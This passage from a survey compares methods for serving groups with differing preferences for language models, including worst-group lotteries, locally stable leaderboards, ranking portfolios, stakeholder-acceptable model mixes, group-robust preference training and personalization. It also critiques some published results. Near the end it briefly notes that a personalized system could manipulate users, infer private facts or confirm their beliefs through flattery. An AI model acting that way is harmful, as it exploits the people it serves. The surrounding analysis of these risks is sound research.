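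Small samples can still mislead under routing, but the harm is limited to the group whose sample is misleading. In the earlier example, 55% of voters in both languages preferred X, but a small Chinese sample favoured Y. The worst-group lottery shifted toward Y for everyone and lowered both groups' true guarantee to about 47%. With separate choices, English-language voters keep X and a guarantee of 50%, and only the Chinese-language voters get Y, with a guarantee of 45%.

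Age and politics are harder to infer from a prompt than language. Suppose each of two groups unanimously prefers a different model, and the service guesses a user's group correctly with probability $r$ and serves that group's favourite. The served model's win rate against the favourite of the user's actual group is then $r/2$. Guessing at random gives 25%, the same as the worst-group lottery, and guessing correctly 80% of the time gives 40%.

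A service can combine the two methods by routing on language and then choosing, within each language, a lottery that protects age groups. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, by Frick and colleagues, extends routing by predicting a ranking for each prompt. The worst-group rule is most useful for groups the service cannot identify and for choices everyone has to share, such as the default for new users.

### Proportional places on one leaderboard

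A public leaderboard is also a shared choice, but its readers can try several of the top models and keep the one they like. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) design a ranking for such readers. They begin with two imaginary populations that rank six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pairwise comparison by 60 to 40, so any method that uses only pooled votes must treat the two populations alike.

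A Bradley–Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top for both populations. In the second population, those three include each user's favourite. In the first, they are the three models that 40% of users like least. If each vote were labelled with the voter's camp, the worst-group rule would choose an even mix of a and f. Haghtalab and colleagues look for a method that works without labels.

Their fairness condition is called local stability. A list $W_k$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ that is not on it,

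$$\Pr\big[\text{a random user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k\big] \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The stability ratio is $k$ times the largest such share, so a list is stable if its ratio is 1 or less. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models form a stable list for every $k$. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. The limit for a list of three is 33.3%, so the list of a, b and c fails with a ratio of 1.2. Replacing c with f fixes it. A list of just a and b passes because its limit is 50%.

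Local stability therefore protects larger groups more. It guarantees a place for the favourite of a group with a share $s$ of users only on lists longer than $1/s$. At the language shares in the Arena analysis, a favourite shared by all Polish-language voters would be guaranteed a place in the top 8, a Russian one in the top 11 and a Chinese one in the top 15. A group of 1% would need a list of more than 100 models. The worst-group rule protects that 1% as much as any other group, but only if the analyst has a label for it. It doesn't protect 30% of users who share a taste but no recorded characteristic, whereas local stability puts a model they like in the top four.

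The algorithm fills the list in rounds. Ignoring sampling error, it works as follows:

1. Find a lottery over lists of $k/2$ models such that, for any other model, at most $2/k$ of users on average prefer it to everything on the list drawn.
2. Pick one of the lists in that lottery. Users count as satisfied if they like this list at least as much as a randomly drawn one at least a quarter of the time. Some list always leaves no more than a quarter of users unsatisfied.
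3. Repeat with the unsatisfied users and half as many places, and continue until the list is full.

The bound on objections comes from adding up the rounds. Suppose a satisfied user prefers some missing model to the chosen list. That user would also prefer it to a randomly drawn list at least a quarter of the time. Since such objections average at most $2/k$, no more than $4 \times 2/k = 8/k$ of users can be in this position after the first round. The next round involves at most a quarter of the users and half as many places, which adds $4/k$. The total is at most

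$$\frac{8}{k} + \frac{4}{k} + \frac{2}{k} + \dots = \frac{16}{k}.$$

This is a ratio of 16, and sampling error makes it somewhat larger. To get a full ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues compute lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and join them end to end, which multiplies the ratio by at most 4.

The proven guarantee is too weak for a real leaderboard. With a ratio of 16, the bound is at least 100% of users for any list of up to 16 models, so it rules out nothing. For a ranking, the bound is also at least 100% for the top 64. The support for the method comes from its simulations, where it did much better than the guarantee.

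In one set of simulations, users belonged to camps, each with a random ranking of 20 models, and each user's ranking differed somewhat from their camp's. The algorithm's lists were stable, but the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking often was not. A second simulation used Arena data, with the 20 largest prompt categories as camps, sized in proportion to their votes. When users stayed close to their camp's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variation, the ranking was stable at every length. The joined-up ranking was stable at every length, as was a simpler method that adds one model at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied, although the simpler method has no proven guarantee.

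The published category weights suggest why the Bradley–Terry ranking failed. It puts a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro sixth, although the preview is the favourite in two categories that hold 30% of the simulated users. That share is above the limits for lists of four and five models but below the limit for three. However, the same ranking puts the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, and that version is the second choice in the larger of the two categories, so these users lose very little. Local stability counts everyone who prefers a missing model, however slightly, so it can require places for two versions of the same model. In one run, the simpler method put the two versions first and second.

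The method also needs data that Arena does not have. It chooses which models each user compares next, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on existing votes. One run of the joined-up ranking used 39,080 simulated users with a median of 24 comparisons each, while a run of the simpler method used 74,150 with a median of 5.

It also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking of the models, which rules out the Spanish votes in the three-model example. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each user agrees with at most two of these three preferences. The shares of users who agree with each preference can therefore total at most 200%, but in the Spanish votes they total 240%. A lottery based on margins can handle such votes, regardless of what produced them.

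### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues use a portfolio, which is a small set of rankings, instead of a single ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the loser a winning probability of at most $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.35$, for example, it must give the actual winner at least 65%. The portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. They aim to cover a share $\nu$ of the votes, such as 95%, with as few rankings as possible.

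They choose from 389 candidates, the global ranking and the 388 group rankings described earlier, in two ways. The greedy method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. The other method is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $t_j$ be 1 if ranking $j$ is in the portfolio and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i$ be 1 if the portfolio covers vote $i$. With $n$ votes, the program is

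$$\text{minimize } \sum_j t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \le \sum_{j \text{ covers } i} t_j, \qquad \sum_i u_i \ge \nu n .$$

Solving this exactly can take a very long time, so they allow fractional solutions and then round the answer. The rounded solution often uses fewer rankings than the greedy one, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it uses seven while the greedy one uses six.

Their main result is that five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21% at the same threshold. They infer that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

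The figure does not support that inference, because high coverage requires no knowledge of voters. If a ranking has score gaps so large that it predicts the winner of every pair with near certainty, then either it or its reverse predicts the result of any vote with near certainty. Together the two rankings cover every vote at any threshold. In the three-model example, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would cover all the English and Spanish votes.

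Five random rankings would cover slightly more votes than the published result. If each ranking is ordered at random but predicts every pair with near certainty, it has an even chance of being right about a given vote. All five are wrong with probability $1/2^5$, or 3.1%, so together they cover 96.9% of votes on average. At the strictest threshold, $\lambda = 0.05$, both of the paper's methods need seven rankings to cover 95%, while five random ones would be enough.

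The selected rankings fit this explanation. At $\lambda = 0.35$, the greedy portfolio consists of rankings from Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge prompts. These groups are small, so fits to them can produce extreme scores by chance. None of the five rankings comes from English, the most common language on the site.

New votes would not solve the problem, because random rankings would cover them equally well. A vote counts as covered if any ranking in the portfolio matches it, so the ranking is in effect chosen after the vote. A useful test would have to choose the ranking beforehand, for example from the prompt's language or the same person's earlier votes. The public Arena data do not identify voters, so only the first option is possible.

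### Portfolios of language models

A portfolio of models is more practical than a portfolio of rankings, because a service can offer its users a short list of models to choose from. Moondra and colleagues report that six models chosen by their method cover twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. The objection about reversed rankings does not apply directly to models, since a model can't be reversed.

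A vote compares only two models, so it doesn't show whether the voter would have liked a third. Moondra and colleagues estimate this from their 389 rankings. They give each ranking $r$ a weight $\sigma(i,r)$ in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual winner of vote $i$. The estimated chance that model $\ell$ would satisfy the voter is

$$q(i,\ell) = \sum_r \sigma(i,r)\, \Pr_r(\ell \text{ beats the winner of vote } i),$$

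or 1 if $\ell$ was itself the winner. In the reported comparison, a model covers the vote if $q$ is at least 80%.

A single vote is weak evidence of which ranking a voter follows. At best it rules out the rankings that placed the loser above the winner, and the rest stay in the average. The estimate therefore relies heavily on the same unreliable group rankings.

The published figures also contradict one another:

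| Selection | Coverage of its first model | Coverage of its first six models |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.5% (DeepSeek R1) | 61.1% |
| Integer program | 16.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 39.3% |
| Global ranking | 10.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 20.9% |

The comparison does not establish that the selected models cover twice as many votes, because its rows must use different measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 16.2% of votes in one row and 10.6% in another. DeepSeek R1 alone covers 29.5%, but the top six models in the global ranking, which include DeepSeek R1, cover only 20.9%, and adding models to a set can't reduce its coverage. A menu is still a sound idea for a service whose users can switch models. To test it, researchers would have to offer people different menus and record how satisfied they are with the model they pick.

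### Evening out satisfaction

If everyone must share one ranking, another option is to spread dissatisfaction evenly. In *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014) measure a voter's dissatisfaction by the Kemeny distance between the shared ranking and the voter's own. Without ties, this is twice the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. Among rankings whose mean distance across voters is close to the lowest possible, they recommend one with a small standard deviation.

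In the simplest example, half the voters rank four candidates A, B, C, D and the other half rank them in reverse. Every possible ranking has a mean distance of 6 from the voters' rankings. Choosing one camp's ranking puts half the voters at distance 0 and the other half at 12, for a standard deviation of 6. Six other rankings put everyone at distance 6, for a standard deviation of 0. If one camp gains a few voters, its ranking has the lowest mean distance, and a few votes the other way would reverse the result. The six rankings keep a standard deviation of 0 in either case.

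They found a similar pattern in 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes. Three common voting methods chose a ranking with a mean distance of 8.62 and a standard deviation of 4.12. Another ranking without ties had a mean distance only slightly higher, at 8.74, and a standard deviation of 3.65. The results for more egalitarian rankings also changed less when the researchers removed 10% or 20% of the votes.

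Equality across a whole ranking is a poor guide to who comes first. In the four-candidate example, A, D, C, B and B, C, D, A are equally egalitarian, although only the first puts one camp's least favourite candidate on top. The criterion also tends to favour ties, and a leaderboard on which every model ties would be useless. For the jokes, declaring all five equal gives by far the lowest standard deviation, 0.63, but also a higher mean distance.

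Arena voters do not submit full rankings, but the same idea can apply to the guarantees of groups. In the three-model example, A alone guarantees 50% to English-speaking voters and 20% to Spanish-speaking ones. The worst-group lottery equalizes the two at 40%, but B alone also equalizes them, at 20%. Equality alone would rate these two options the same, so Contucci and colleagues restrict the choice to rankings with a nearly optimal mean. With 70% English weight, that restriction leaves little besides A, and Spanish-speaking voters gain almost nothing. They do gain when the two languages have equal weight, because an even mix of A and C then guarantees 50% overall, the same as A alone, and 35% in each group. The egalitarian criterion is therefore best for choosing among options that are about equally good on average. The worst-group rule gives up overall win rate to raise the lowest guarantee.

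### Lotteries that stakeholders accept or reject

Sometimes the people affected have definite requirements, and a developer only needs to know whether a mix of models meets them. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version gives a harmful reply to 0.9% and refuses 3%. If 55% of conversations go to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one, the overall rates are 0.46% and 9.6%. This mix satisfies both a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a customer who allows 10% refusals, which neither version does alone.

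If a regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version. The customer's limit allows at most 58%, so someone's requirement has to go unmet. In a companion paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, the same authors minimize the number of stakeholders who reject the mix. By that measure, sending 75% or 100% of conversations to the cautious version is equally good, since only the customer objects. But the refusal rate exceeds the customer's limit by 2 points in one case and by 5 in the other. Their later paper therefore minimizes the size of the violations,

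$$V_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $v_i$ is the violation for stakeholder $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the average violation, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest one.

Counting rejections can lead to the opposite choice from the worst-group rule. The three-model example has six win rates, one for each opponent in each language. Suppose each win rate has its own stakeholder, who rejects anything below 45%. A alone gets one rejection, because it wins only 20% against C among Spanish votes. The worst-group lottery gets three, each for a win rate of 40%. The counting rule therefore selects A and leaves Spanish-speaking voters with the original problem. Counting rejections makes sense for requirements that are either met or unmet, such as a legal limit, but not for win rates, where 40% is much better than 20%.

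Minimizing the largest violation is closer to the worst-group rule but treats strong preferences differently. The developer learns only whether a stakeholder accepts a proposed mix, not how strongly the stakeholder feels, so Teh and Goldberg measure how far the mix is from the boundary of what the stakeholder accepts. Suppose one group prefers X by 55 to 45, another prefers Y by 95 to 5, and each accepts only mixes that win at least 50%. By this measure, the best mix is half X and half Y. The worst-group rule would give Y 90%, because it takes the margins into account. When vote counts are available, an analyst has no reason to discard the margins unless they believe that strong majorities should not have extra influence.

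The companion paper also shows that when a developer asks a random sample of stakeholders, the sample size needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the total number of stakeholders. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a mix based on 120 chosen at random had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the best possible mix. If the developer instead chooses whom to ask without randomness, and there are at least three versions, the resulting mix may fail everyone who was not asked, even when a mix that suits them exists.

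### The same objective in training

Training can change the answers a model gives, while mixing finished models can only combine their existing answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group objective during training. It builds on direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The method minimizes the training loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when that group's losses are large. These weights determine how strongly each example changes the model.

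A variant tested on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and it made the five countries' losses more equal. The method combines routing and compromise. Each training prompt includes the country, so the model can learn to answer differently for each one, and the countries compete only because they share the same model and training.

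The experiment treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one, which removed most of the disagreement within each country before training began. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they describe a version that balances worst-group and average performance. Brodkey and colleagues also objected, as discussed earlier, that a group's loss can be high simply because its preferences are hard to predict.

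Later work has extended the approach. *TPO* (2026) optimizes for worst cases at three levels to try to make training more reliable across user populations. *DARC* (2026) accounts for disagreement when a trained model generates its answer. Ramesh and colleagues call their method GRPO, but the abbreviation more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts that unrelated method to users with different preferences.

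In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for proportionality instead of worst-group protection, and they do not use group labels. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, standard training and maximal lotteries both put all the probability on the first. Random dictatorship would match the shares exactly, but pairwise votes are not enough to determine them, as the example with two populations and six models shows. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the votes.

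In the three-model example, the pooled votes nearly determine what share of people rank each model first. That share can't exceed the model's lowest win rate against any rival. With 70% English weight, the limit is 62% for A and 20% each for B and C. The three shares must add up to 100%, so A's is between 60% and 62%. A lottery with 60% on A and 20% on each of the others guarantees a 38% win rate in both languages, almost as much as the worst-group lottery, without using language labels.

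Proportionality does much less for a small group than the worst-group rule does. In the earlier example, where 99% of voters prefer X and 1% prefer Y, a proportional lottery gives Y a weight of 1%. This guarantees the small group a win rate of only 0.5%, but lowers the overall guarantee by just half a point. The worst-group rule guarantees that group 25%, but lowers the overall guarantee by 24.5 points. Proportionality is preferable for someone who thinks a group's influence should grow with its size, or who has no trustworthy group labels.

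### Personalization and its limits

Routing can even treat each person as a separate group. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on average preferences serves a typical user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a single model becomes direct. Someone who likes caveats and is also in the minority on formality and length gets a model that goes against all three of their preferences. Gârbacea argues that personalization helps such people without making anyone else worse off. In the three-model example, replacing A with separate lotteries likewise raises the Spanish guarantee from 20% to 50% and leaves the English one unchanged.

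A company can reduce the cost of personalizing a model for each user by storing a small set of adjustments to a shared model instead of a full model per user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such sets on a single graphics processor. Evidence that personalization helps users is more limited. Gârbacea reports gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's past texts to produce output that fits that person, but these gains do not show that people prefer the answers.

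Each person also provides little data. Distinguishing an 80–20 preference between two models from an even split takes about 16 votes, and few users will provide that many for a single pair. Personalized systems therefore have to borrow information from similar users, which again requires deciding which groups to use. Gârbacea considers the objection that preferences change with mood and context, and replies that some, such as a taste for short answers, are fairly stable.

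The more serious objections concern safety. A system with information about a person's beliefs and weaknesses can manipulate them more effectively, infer private facts such as their health or political views, and keep confirming what they already think. Gârbacea replies that using a single model for everyone is also a form of manipulation, because it imposes the majority's norms. This reply is incomplete, because outsiders can inspect a model that behaves the same way for everyone much more easily than millions of private variations.

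Gârbacea proposes personalizing only within limits. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can adapt freely. Value-laden or sensitive topics need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy and protection from harm should be the same for everyone. Pairwise votes do not separate these categories, because a voter may choose an answer for its tone, accuracy or flattery. A system that learns from one person's votes could therefore adapt beyond these limits.

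Personalization also requires a default for people the system has no information about, such as new users and those who refuse to share their data. A worst-group lottery is one candidate, and the compromise matters less if users soon move on to something chosen for them.
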